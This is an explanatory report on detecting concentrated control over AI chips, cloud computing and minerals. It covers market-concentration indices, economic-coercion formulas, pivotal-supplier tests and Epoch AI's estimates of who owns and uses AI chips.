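# Detecting concentrated control over AI chips, cloud computing and data

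## What does it mean to control a critical AI input?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need specialised chips, data centres to run them in, electricity and data. Some of these inputs are critical, meaning that people cannot develop or use AI without them and cannot quickly replace them. A few firms and countries supply most of the advanced chips and much of the rented computing capacity, which economists call concentration. Control, by contrast, is the ability to decide who gets an input and on what terms. It can come from ownership, a contract, the law or technical access, such as an administrator's ability to switch off a server.

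Whoever decides who gets an input may also be able to coerce people, making them act against their wishes by threatening to take it away. Governments, auditors and researchers have begun to look for this power in the AI supply chain. It is hard to detect because the things they can count, such as chips, market shares and incidents, are only loosely related to it.

### From minerals to models

The supply chain starts with minerals. Refineries turn ores into silicon, gallium, rare earths, graphite and other materials used in chips and the equipment that powers them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the whole supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) points out that the bottleneck is usually refining rather than mining. Gallium, for example, is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, and one country produces nearly all of it.

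Chip factories need wafers of refined silicon, a chip design and a machine to print the design on the wafers. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes these steps. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the circuits with specialised software and leave the manufacturing to others. Lithography tools print the circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The newest chips need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells tools that use it. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, fabricate the processors, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates this step for AI. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit.

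The result is an accelerator, a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from Nvidia, whose CUDA software has become the standard way to program them. Other firms mount the accelerators in server racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that this part of the chain is much harder to trace because it involves many components and spans Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. Data-centre operators install the racks and add power, cooling and networking, and cloud companies rent out the computing capacity. A developer uses that capacity to train a model on data (text, images and the labels that human annotators attach to them). The finished model also needs chips each time someone uses it.

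The AI supply chain has loops. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The same company is often upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, as when a cloud company also trains models. Users' data may also flow back to the developer whose model they use.

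A chokepoint is a step that users depend on heavily and can hardly replace. ASML's lithography is the usual example. Size is a poor guide to where chokepoints lie. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that no single ranking can capture revenue, factory capacity, technical ability and control of an irreplaceable input, because they are different forms of importance.

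### One set of chips, three parties

Suppose a small developer trains its models on AI chips rented from the cloud company that owns them. Suppose also that a state's export law covers both shipment and remote use of these chips, and that the cloud company must obey it. The developer, the company and the state each have some control over the chips, but of different kinds.

The cloud company owns the chips. The developer uses them but cannot stop anyone else from using similar ones. The ability to cut off someone's access is a separate form of control, and owning the chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The state owns no chips but can still end the developer's access by refusing a licence. The cloud company owns all the chips, but its contract or a court may forbid it to suspend a paying customer.

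Gaining something by threatening a cut-off takes more than the ability to impose one, and depends mostly on the developer's alternatives. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) bases its account of power on a participation constraint, which means that a target gives in only if doing so leaves it no worse off than refusing. If the developer earns V with the chips and could earn W after losing them, and the concession demanded would cost it C, it complies only if V − C is at least W. The largest concession the threat can extract is therefore V − W.

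Suppose the developer earns $10 million a year with the rented chips and would earn $9 million after moving to a rival cloud. The cloud company can then extract a concession worth at most $1 million by threatening to cut off access. If the state makes the threat instead, its law also covers the rival's chips, so the developer has nowhere to move. The developer would then earn perhaps $2 million without the chips, and the state could extract up to $8 million. The chips and the customer are the same in both cases, but they differ in substitutability, the ease with which a user can replace a supplier or an input, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

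V − W is only an upper limit, because it leaves out whether the developer believes the threat and what carrying it out would cost the party that makes it (a cloud company that suspends a customer loses the rent). Clayton and colleagues add that targets who see a threat coming can reduce this power before anyone uses it, for instance by producing more of the input at home.

Competition economists worry more often about market power, the ability to charge more than cost or to keep rivals out. One example is an exclusive agreement that stops rivals from getting computing capacity, which the OECD lists among arrangements that may warrant intervention. A power to coerce can get its holder a wider range of concessions. For Clayton and colleagues, a target under pressure might pay a mark-up, but it might also hand over technology, stop trading with someone or change a policy.

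The power to overcharge customers and the power to coerce them do not always go together. Akimitsu observes that an upstream material such as a refined mineral makes up so little of a finished product's cost that a rise in its price barely changes that cost. A chip buyer would hardly notice a higher gallium price but would certainly notice if there were no gallium. Conversely, a firm may overcharge thousands of customers slightly without being able to make any of them do anything in particular.

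### Firms, states, and states acting through firms

The cloud company might coerce the developer for its own ends by telling it to sign an exclusive contract or lose its account. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls the broader condition private governance. A provider's terms of service can determine what research a customer may do and when the provider may suspend an account, and customers find such terms difficult to negotiate. The risk is greatest where people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. Marciniak does not object to size in itself.

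A state coerces directly when it withholds something it owns, such as a state refinery's output or time on a public supercomputer. But private companies hold the inputs in much of the AI supply chain, so a state that wants to withhold one of these has to act through the companies.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how this works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Businesses build international networks for efficiency, and newcomers tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections, so a few hubs eventually carry most of the traffic. Nobody designed these hubs as tools of foreign policy, but a state with authority over one can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.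 In the example, the state would use the panopticon effect by making the cloud company report what the developer was running, and the chokepoint effect by making the company close the account.

To control a hub, a state needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that allow the government to give it orders, so having the hub on its territory is not enough. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, with the internet. Together with its allies, the United States could oblige SWIFT both to supply information and to cut others off. It could get information from the internet's hub companies without any ally's help, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they exclude another country, a limit that a count of hubs would not have predicted.

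How far the argument applies to AI is less certain. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as an area where similar processes seem to be at work. They also distinguish the chokepoint effect from two older sources of state power: a large home market that foreigners want to sell to, and one country's reliance on another for a particular good. A cloud platform looks a lot like a hub, but buying a mineral that another country refines looks more like ordinary reliance on a supplier.

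Investigators benefit from knowing whether a firm or a state is doing the coercing, because the two leave different evidence. A firm's power shows in contracts and account settings, and a state's shows in statutes and licences. When a state acts through a firm, investigators have to examine both kinds of evidence, and the firm may be complying unwillingly and losing revenue with each order.

### Power that nobody has used

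The power in the example can exist even though nobody has threatened anyone yet. It is declared if its holder has announced it, legislated it or written it into a contract, as with an export law in force or a suspension clause in the rental contract, whether or not anyone has used it. It is latent if the company's engineers could lock the account but no law, contract or announcement mentions the possibility. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) treats power as a disposition by definition, so someone can have it without exercising it, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

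Forgetting this leads to two errors, which the political philosopher Peter Morriss described in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. Steven Lukes explains both in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005) and traces Morriss's account to earlier work by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The vehicle fallacy is mistaking the resources behind a power for the power itself. Lukes's example is the United States in Vietnam, which had military superiority but could not get its way. The exercise fallacy is mistaking the use of power for the power itself, so that an actor who has never visibly prevailed over anyone seems to have none. Lukes finds this fallacy in the work of Robert Dahl and other American political scientists who judged power by who won when decisions were made.

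Measuring control by market share risks the vehicle fallacy, which is to mistake the resources that can give someone power for power itself. A cloud company with half the market may have no control over a developer whose software runs on any provider's cloud. A provider with 5% of the market has strong control over a customer who wrote all its software for that provider's own chips. Market shares can also misidentify who holds control. Clayton and colleagues discuss the threat to withhold ASML's machines from China as an instrument of state power, but a table of lithography sales would list ASML and no government.

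Keith Dowding disputes that this is a fallacy. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), he replies to Morriss that power can be equated with resources if they are measured relationally, because the power of money depends on how much of it other people have. His reply has some force here, since a market share is a relative measure and a count of chips is not. Akimitsu defends concentration figures on related grounds. The study accepts the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, partly because efficient firms also win large shares. But it holds that the figures do reveal a real bottleneck at steps such as lithography, where users have few or no substitutes. That seems right, but the argument depends entirely on the claim about substitutes, which an investigator has to establish separately because market shares don't measure it.

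Counting incidents risks the exercise fallacy, which is to confuse having power with using it. Suppose a regulator finds that in ten years the cloud company never suspended a customer to win a concession. The company may lack the power to do so, or its customers may have guessed what it wanted and complied. Lukes gives the example of journalists who censor themselves under authoritarian governments to show that power can work without any action by its holder.

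Lukes accepts that resources and past uses of power are both evidence of power. But an investigator wants to know what would happen if the holder threatened to withhold an input, and any answer rests on conjecture about circumstances that have not arisen. The answer also has to be specific to that input. Dahl insisted, as Menge recounts, that influence over one matter does not imply influence over another. A state that can cut off a developer's chip supply, for example, may have no control over the developer's data.

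### Who looks, and what they can see

In an audit, someone entitled to see records, contracts or systems examines them at one point in time. Monitoring means collecting the same information repeatedly to detect changes. An auditor could find the suspension clause in the developer's rental contract. Someone monitoring the market might notice over several quarters that rival clouds had stopped offering comparable chips, making the unchanged clause more dangerous.

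Competition authorities do both, and can often compel companies to hand over documents. Akimitsu complains that regulators have focused too closely on models, where concentration is lowest, citing the 2023 review of foundation models (large general-purpose models) by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority and the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study of partnerships between cloud companies and model developers. Financial supervisors ask banks and insurers which cloud companies they could not do without. Export-control agencies grant licences and check where chips end up. State audit offices examine what governments buy and whether other agencies do their job. Few of these bodies can compel evidence abroad, and the supply chain crosses many borders. In *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the OECD says fast-changing AI markets are increasingly hard to monitor and calls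 for cross-border co-operation.

Independent researchers usually have no right to see private records, so they work from public ones. Cen and colleagues wrote software that runs Google searches month by month, starting from 36 model providers, and uses a language model to extract relationships between organisations from the pages it finds. The collection covers November 2022 to October 2026 and includes more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. Anyone can check a relationship against the document it came from. But public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, and their coverage is densest around the large model providers. A small developer's rental contract, with its suspension clause, would probably never appear in the collection.

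## Which measurements show that control is concentrated?

Outsiders can collect market shares more easily than any other evidence of control. Economists usually combine the shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If four cloud companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one.

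Squaring gives extra weight to big suppliers. The largest company in the example has 40% of the market but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives about 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 suppliers of equal size.

### What the 1,800 threshold means

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, classes a US market as highly concentrated if its index exceeds 1,800. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000, and one split equally among six scores 1,667. High concentration is not itself illegal, but the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The companies may rebut the presumption. If the companies with 30% and 10% in the example merged, the index would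 rise by 2 × 30 × 10 = 600. The test covers only mergers, so it would not apply to a company that grew to 90% of a market without buying other companies.

The 1,800 threshold is a convention. US agencies used it from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and went back to 1,800 in 2023, citing experience and evidence that the guideline does not describe. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the FTC, decided to keep the 2023 version, according to *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025). The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in April 2026, use different thresholds, with safe harbours for mergers that leave the index below 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*. The 1,800 figure gives some idea of what counts as high, though nothing changes abruptly when a market passes it.

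### The AI supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu scored the steps of the AI supply chain on this scale, using figures current in July 2026. The table shows the main results and adds the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same score.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 | OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models |
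| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US Geological Survey |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML is the only maker |

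Concentration is lowest for models and cloud and much higher for the hardware and minerals behind them. Moderate errors in the shares would not close this gap. But the figures vary in quality, and Akimitsu attaches a confidence label to each. The gallium shares come from official statistics, while the packaging and memory shares are estimates by market-research firms. The cloud shares measure revenue, as a proxy for computing capacity, which nobody has counted on a comparable basis. The model figure covers one platform on one day, 20 July 2026, and leaves out everyone who buys directly from a model's developer. Counting the frontier models that each developer released in 2025 instead gives an index of only about 490 for models.

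Sources often group small suppliers together as "others", and Akimitsu leaves this group out of the index, so the results are lower bounds. The omission makes little difference for packaging, where the index of 8,100 is 90 squared. Even if one company had the remaining 10%, it would add only 100 points. The study gives no index for AI accelerators because only the leading firm's share, about 86%, is available. With that share, the index must lie between 7,396, which is 86 squared, and 7,592, the value if a single rival had all the rest. This range depends on the 86% figure, which is an analyst's estimate, and it describes concentration among the companies that sell the chips, which may differ from concentration among those that end up with them.

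A bigger choice is whether to count companies or countries. On OpenRouter in July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity and American ones 33%. Squaring those shares and adding them gives 5,445, nearly five times the figure for individual providers on the same platform. The three largest cloud companies, which together hold 63% of the market, are all American, so counting by country gives the cloud market a score of at least 63 squared, or 3,969. The right count depends on who could order a customer cut off. If a government can direct every company on its territory, competition among those companies gives a foreign customer little protection.

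Even the count by country can mislead, because some inputs are harder to withdraw than others. The Chinese models behind the 66% are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. China could stop its developers from publishing the next version, but it could not delete the copies people already have. American companies have about the same share of the cloud market, but they can lock a customer's account within minutes.

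Measured concentration also depends on the stage of production, most of all for minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the world's cobalt reserves and mines 73% of the output, but China, with 1.3% of the reserves, refines 79% of the metal. An investigator who measured only reserves would name the wrong country as the one in control. For graphite, Akimitsu's index is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing.

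Electricity does not fit on the scale because an input can be very scarce without being concentrated. Nobody has a dominant share of electricity, yet a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid.

### Concentration and market power

Economists who study competition tend to distrust arguments that start from an HHI. From the 1950s into the 1970s, researchers commonly compared profits or prices across industries with different levels of concentration and treated the correlation as the effect of weak competition. *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton, 2019) explains why specialists gave this up. One problem is that the same correlation can have different causes. Two rivals may merge and raise their prices. A company may find a cheaper way to produce, undersell its rivals and gain both market share and a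 higher profit margin while its customers pay less. Or buyers may find it easier to shop around and move to the company with the best product. Concentration rises in all three cases, but only the merger clearly hurts customers.

Berry and colleagues also cite a 1983 study by Ravenscraft that examined companies' market shares and their industries' concentration together. Margins rose with a company's own share but barely rose, or even fell, with its industry's concentration. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every company in a concentrated industry can overcharge.

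The index alone cannot show how far prices exceed costs, even in the Cournot model, the textbook model that links the index to prices most closely. In that model, rival firms each choose how much to produce. The average margin, meaning the share of the price above the cost of making one more unit, equals the index divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%). With an index of 1,800, written as 0.18, the margin is 18% of the price if the elasticity is 1 and 6% if it is 3. Two markets with identical market shares can therefore differ threefold in their margins, depending on how easily buyers can do without the product. Berry and colleagues add that the Cournot model describes few real industries well.

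*Protecting Competition in the American Economy* (Shapiro, 2019) argues for stricter merger control and closer scrutiny of the big technology companies. According to Akimitsu's summary, Shapiro still objects to concentration figures, partly because a national total may not correspond to any market in which customers really choose. Economists have looked for a less ambiguous measure, and much recent work uses the markup of price over cost, as *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (Basu, 2019) explains. But markups are difficult to observe, and on Akimitsu's reading, *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Syverson, 2019) warns that estimates of them from company accounts also rest on strong assumptions.

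Two studies that Akimitsu cites show how much measured concentration depends on where the boundary of a market is drawn. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. Both can happen because a national chain that opens in a town with a single shop increases its national share and gives the town a second choice. Benkard and colleagues defined product markets narrowly, roughly as a competition agency would, and found that the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019.

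Akimitsu defends the AI figures as evidence of real bottlenecks by pointing to how the study draws these boundaries. Each market is a single technical operation that buyers can hardly avoid, such as packaging a chip or refining gallium. Where the boundary is debatable, as with cloud computing, the study uses the broader market, which gives a lower figure.

High concentration scores are convincing for some steps in the supply chain and less so for others. An analyst can push any index to 10,000 by narrowing the market until it contains one product, so choosing a narrow market amounts to claiming that substitutes are poor. Chipmakers without extreme-ultraviolet machines can still print some advanced chips with the previous generation of lithography tools, by exposing each wafer several times at greater cost. Gallium has no material substitute in chips, but Akimitsu cites an assessment that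 existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield about five times the world's current gallium production if they installed the equipment to recover it. A factory that needs gallium next month still faces a near-monopoly, but a government planning ten years ahead has time to develop other sources.

Competition agencies usually decide which products belong to a market by asking whether a company that was the only seller of them could profitably raise the price by a small amount, often 5%. This test suits their purpose of preventing overcharging. To detect the power to coerce, it would be better to ask what buyers would do if the supply stopped, and how long it would take them.

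The argument about causes is a weaker objection here than in the debate over prices. Berry and colleagues want to know how a company became large because an efficient giant may be good for its customers. But a customer facing a cut-off needs another supplier, even if the current one earned its market share honestly. The HHI does not measure whether anyone else can supply the input.

### Measuring what the target would lose

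*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a state's power over a target country as the profit that the country's producers would lose if the state withheld the inputs it controls. The measure accounts for substitutes by counting the loss after the producers have rearranged their purchases as well as they can. This is the same idea as V − W for the developer with rented chips, expressed in percentage terms.

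Their calculation begins with imports. Let ω be the share of a country's spending on some foreign input that goes to suppliers the state controls. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, which is high if one supplier's product can easily stand in for another's. If the state cuts off its suppliers, the cost of the foreign input rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

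The factor follows from what happens to the suppliers who remain. Before the cut-off they received a fraction 1 − ω of the spending, and afterwards they receive all of it, so their share has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − ω). Now suppose the input as a whole becomes 1% more expensive compared with one supplier's version. Buyers take σ% more of that version relative to the whole. Since it is also 1% cheaper relative to the whole, its share of spending grows by only about (σ − 1)%. The remaining suppliers have not changed their prices. Their larger share must therefore come entirely from a rise in the cost of the input as a whole, and working backwards from the growth in their share to that rise means taking the root of order σ − 1. (Cost here means the cost of getting equally good use out of the input, so it rises when a buyer has to make do with a worse-fitting version.)

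If the state controls 85% of the supply, the remaining suppliers' share grows 6.7-fold, and if it controls 95%, it grows 20-fold. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which gives these increases in cost:

| Share controlled (ω) | Cost multiplied by, at σ = 6 | Cost multiplied by, at σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

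Raising a dominant supplier's share from 85% to 95% increases its squared share by about a quarter, from 7,225 to 9,025, but quadruples the cost of a cut-off at the lower elasticity (σ = 1.78). The last few per cent of a market therefore matter far more than an HHI indicates, so even a small fall in a dominant share can help those who depend on it. At the same elasticity, if a state's share of an input falls from 90% to 80%, the factor drops from about 19 to about 8. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market can be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The power that the dominant supplier loses does not pass to the new provider, since a 10% share gives little leverage.

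The factor is only one part of the full measure, because a country suffers less from a cut-off if it makes some of the input at home or spends little on it. Suppose a country buys half of some manufactured input at home and half abroad, and a state controls 95% of the foreign half. Clayton and colleagues treat domestic products as poorer substitutes for imports than imports are for each other, with an elasticity of 3 instead of 6. A cut-off then makes the input as a whole 24% more expensive, compared with 82% for the foreign part alone. If the input accounts for 5% of producers' spending, their total costs rise by about 1%. Their profits fall by about 4%, because costs in the model are four times profits.

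Clayton and colleagues apply the full measure to 2019 trade data and find that nearly all of China's power comes from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. Financial services are a small part of most countries' spending, so a ranking of industries by size would put finance well down the list. But the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services a country buys abroad, and substitutes are poor.

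The elasticities are more doubtful than the market shares. The figure for goods comes from research on international trade in general, and the one for finance is a weighted average of two estimates, 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. Neither is specific to AI chips or cloud computing, and Clayton and colleagues describe the trade elasticity as notoriously difficult to estimate. The choice of elasticity also affects the result much more than an error of a few points in the market share would. If one source supplied 86% of a country's imported accelerators, a cut-off would multiply their cost by about 1.5 at an elasticity of 6 and by about 7 at an elasticity of 2.

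Estimating an elasticity for accelerators would require observing how buyers switch between chips when relative prices change. This is difficult when sellers ration their output, since a buyer may take a rival chip only because no other was available. The elasticity would also vary by customer, and would be lower for a developer whose software depends on Nvidia's CUDA than for one whose software already runs on several kinds of chip.

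Clayton and colleagues also calculate power for coalitions, assuming that a leading state can persuade its allies to join in a threat. Their American coalition includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory have their headquarters inside it. High-bandwidth memory has an index of 4,174 when the firms are counted separately. If the coalition's governments acted together, the controlled share would be 100%, and the formula would give an infinite cost. The degree of concentration therefore depends on how far allied governments would co-operate, which cannot be determined from market data.

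The measure is probably too low for some AI inputs. The simplified version that Clayton and colleagues use for their main estimates assumes that when a category of inputs becomes more expensive, producers use less of it and more of something else, keeping their spending on it constant. A chip factory cannot do that with gallium because it needs a certain amount per wafer. Multiplying the rise in cost by gallium's tiny share of spending would therefore make a stoppage look trivial. The broad categories can also hide such cases, and Clayton and colleagues give China's possible dominance of rare earths and other semiconductor minerals as an example.

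Another reason is that their estimates describe the medium run, when producers have had time to find new suppliers. A developer whose cloud account closes tonight will have much worse options tomorrow than in a year.

### Suppliers that a market cannot do without

The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the target as much as it wants at their old prices. This is reasonable for a small country buying ordinary manufactured goods. It fails when every factory is already running at full capacity, because the remaining suppliers then have nothing more to sell.

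Electricity regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Electricity is expensive to store, and most consumers hardly react to hourly wholesale prices, so a small shortfall can give a power company great leverage. Regulators therefore test whether a supplier is pivotal, meaning that the system could not meet demand without it. The residual supply index is the capacity of all the other suppliers divided by total demand. If it is below 1, the supplier is pivotal.

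In a hypothetical market with a total capacity of 100, the largest supplier has 30 and seven others have 10 each. On a busy day, demand is 90 but the other suppliers can provide only 70. The largest supplier's residual supply index is therefore 70/90 = 0.78, and 20 units of demand would go unmet if it withdrew. On a quiet day, demand is 60, so the index is 70/60 = 1.17 and the others can meet demand without it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculated from capacity, is 1,600 on both days, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

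If demand rises to 95 units, even the small suppliers become indispensable, because removing any one of them leaves only 90 units of capacity. A company with a tenth of the market then has power over the market, but it would lose that power as soon as demand fell or someone built a new plant. Suppliers can also be indispensable as a group even when none is indispensable alone, so PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, tests suppliers in groups of three.

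The pivotal supplier test is easy to apply to AI hardware, at least in principle. Akimitsu's HHI of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory corresponds to market shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. If those shares also reflect capacity, even the smallest of the three makers becomes pivotal once demand exceeds 79% of their combined capacity, though a glance at the shares would suggest that only the leader matters. The test adds little for advanced packaging, since TSMC's 90% share makes it pivotal unless demand falls below a tenth of total capacity. It is most useful for markets in the middle of the concentration range, such as cloud, where the HHI looks reassuring but a rush for computing capacity could make a supplier pivotal within months.

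Chips differ from electricity in that delivered chips keep working if their maker stops shipping. A cut-off in chips therefore hurts expansion first, while a cut-off in cloud capacity takes effect at once. Buyers can also stockpile chips and postpone projects. When measuring how much capacity could replace a supplier's, an investigator should subtract capacity already promised to other customers under long contracts and count the rest only if the customer's software can run on it.

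A coercer also rarely withdraws from the whole market. Suppose the largest supplier is selling all 30 of its units on the busy day and drops a customer that uses 5. Its rivals are selling 60 and have 10 to spare, so the customer can move, even though the market as a whole could not do without that supplier. A customer that uses 20 could replace all of it only if some of the rivals' other customers switched to the capacity it left behind, and they may be tied to contracts or software. Being pivotal is therefore a warning sign, but whether a particular customer is trapped depends on its size and on whether other customers can move.

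Grid operators can run the test continuously because they know each plant's capacity and measure demand as it happens. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing keep much of the equivalent information private. Order books are a poor substitute during a shortage, because anxious buyers may place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras later. The duplicate orders make demand look higher, and every supplier look more indispensable, than it is.

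## How is control over AI chips traced?

Chipmakers know who buys their chips but rarely publish the names, and no public register lists who owns the chips afterwards. The fullest public account comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. Sales figures alone are not enough for these estimates, because some developers rent chips and depend on the company that bought them for day-to-day access.

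### From sales to owners

Epoch starts by dividing chipmakers' published quarterly revenue by the chip prices that analysts and journalists report, which gives a rough number of chips sold. It also uses direct counts where a company or an analyst has given them.

Some chips are much faster than others, so Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, measured as the maximum number of calculations on 8-bit numbers it can do per second. Google's newest TPU in the data can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software, so it can overstate a customer's alternatives.

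Sales data that Epoch published on 8 January 2026 put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch's later figure for the end of 2025 is roughly 20 million.

Epoch then divides the chips among owners. It counts Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design for themselves, and assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's are harder to place because it has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers. For these, Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence:

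- Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers.
- Analysts have estimated how much each of these customers buys. They put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of the data-centre part was about 21%.
- Capital spending provides a check. Analysts gave Meta about 11% of data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's investment just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch therefore raised the share to about 13%.

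The last step corrects for discounts, since the biggest customers pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the average price is the full price times (1 − hd), while they pay the full price times (1 − d). Each dollar therefore buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, they get 1.03 to 1.06 times as many.

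Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses this method to estimate that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these were its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Epoch AI calculates that the five largest US owners (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI release describes the same change as a slight rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. The rise seems reliable, but a difference of a few percentage points between two of these figures means little.

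Summing the squares of the owners' shares gives an HHI of very roughly 1,200 to 1,600, compared with at least 7,396 for accelerator sales. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than supply when measured by company. But the five largest owners are all American, so the US share is at least 71% and the HHI by country is at least 5,041 (71 squared).

Epoch runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because some errors shift both estimates in the same direction. For example, if Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has overestimated every customer's chip count. The ranges reflect only the uncertainties Epoch included in the model, and it chose many of the inputs by judgement.

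### Who uses the chips

Epoch assigns chips to owners without applying a strict legal test. If a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors, Epoch usually credits all the chips to the technology company, and it ignores any lender who holds them as collateral. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch credits them to the cloud company. Epoch's list of owners is therefore closest to a list of the companies that could switch the chips off.

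In September 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of chip use by five leading developers, covering research, training and running finished models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The table compares the chips these developers use with the chips they or their parent companies own, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developers (90% range) |
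|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |

OpenAI ranks near the bottom by ownership of AI chips but probably first by use, although the estimated range for its use overlaps almost completely with Google DeepMind's. Google's developers use about a third of the chips Google owns. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, or runs other Google products such as search and advertising.

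The evidence is weaker for estimates of use than for estimates of ownership, and its quality varies by company. It is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chip numbers by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the first would account for 60% of the power, so this method would assign it 60 of every 100 megawatts of new capacity.

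Epoch checked the result against OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion. At the prices then, that was enough to rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from the power figure. For the end of 2024, the methods agree less closely, giving 506,000 and 384,000, though their ranges overlap.

The 1.4-gigawatt power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing in 2025. Anthropic may use cheaper chips or have expanded late in the year, or the two companies may count differently. Epoch allows for a bigger error in this figure.

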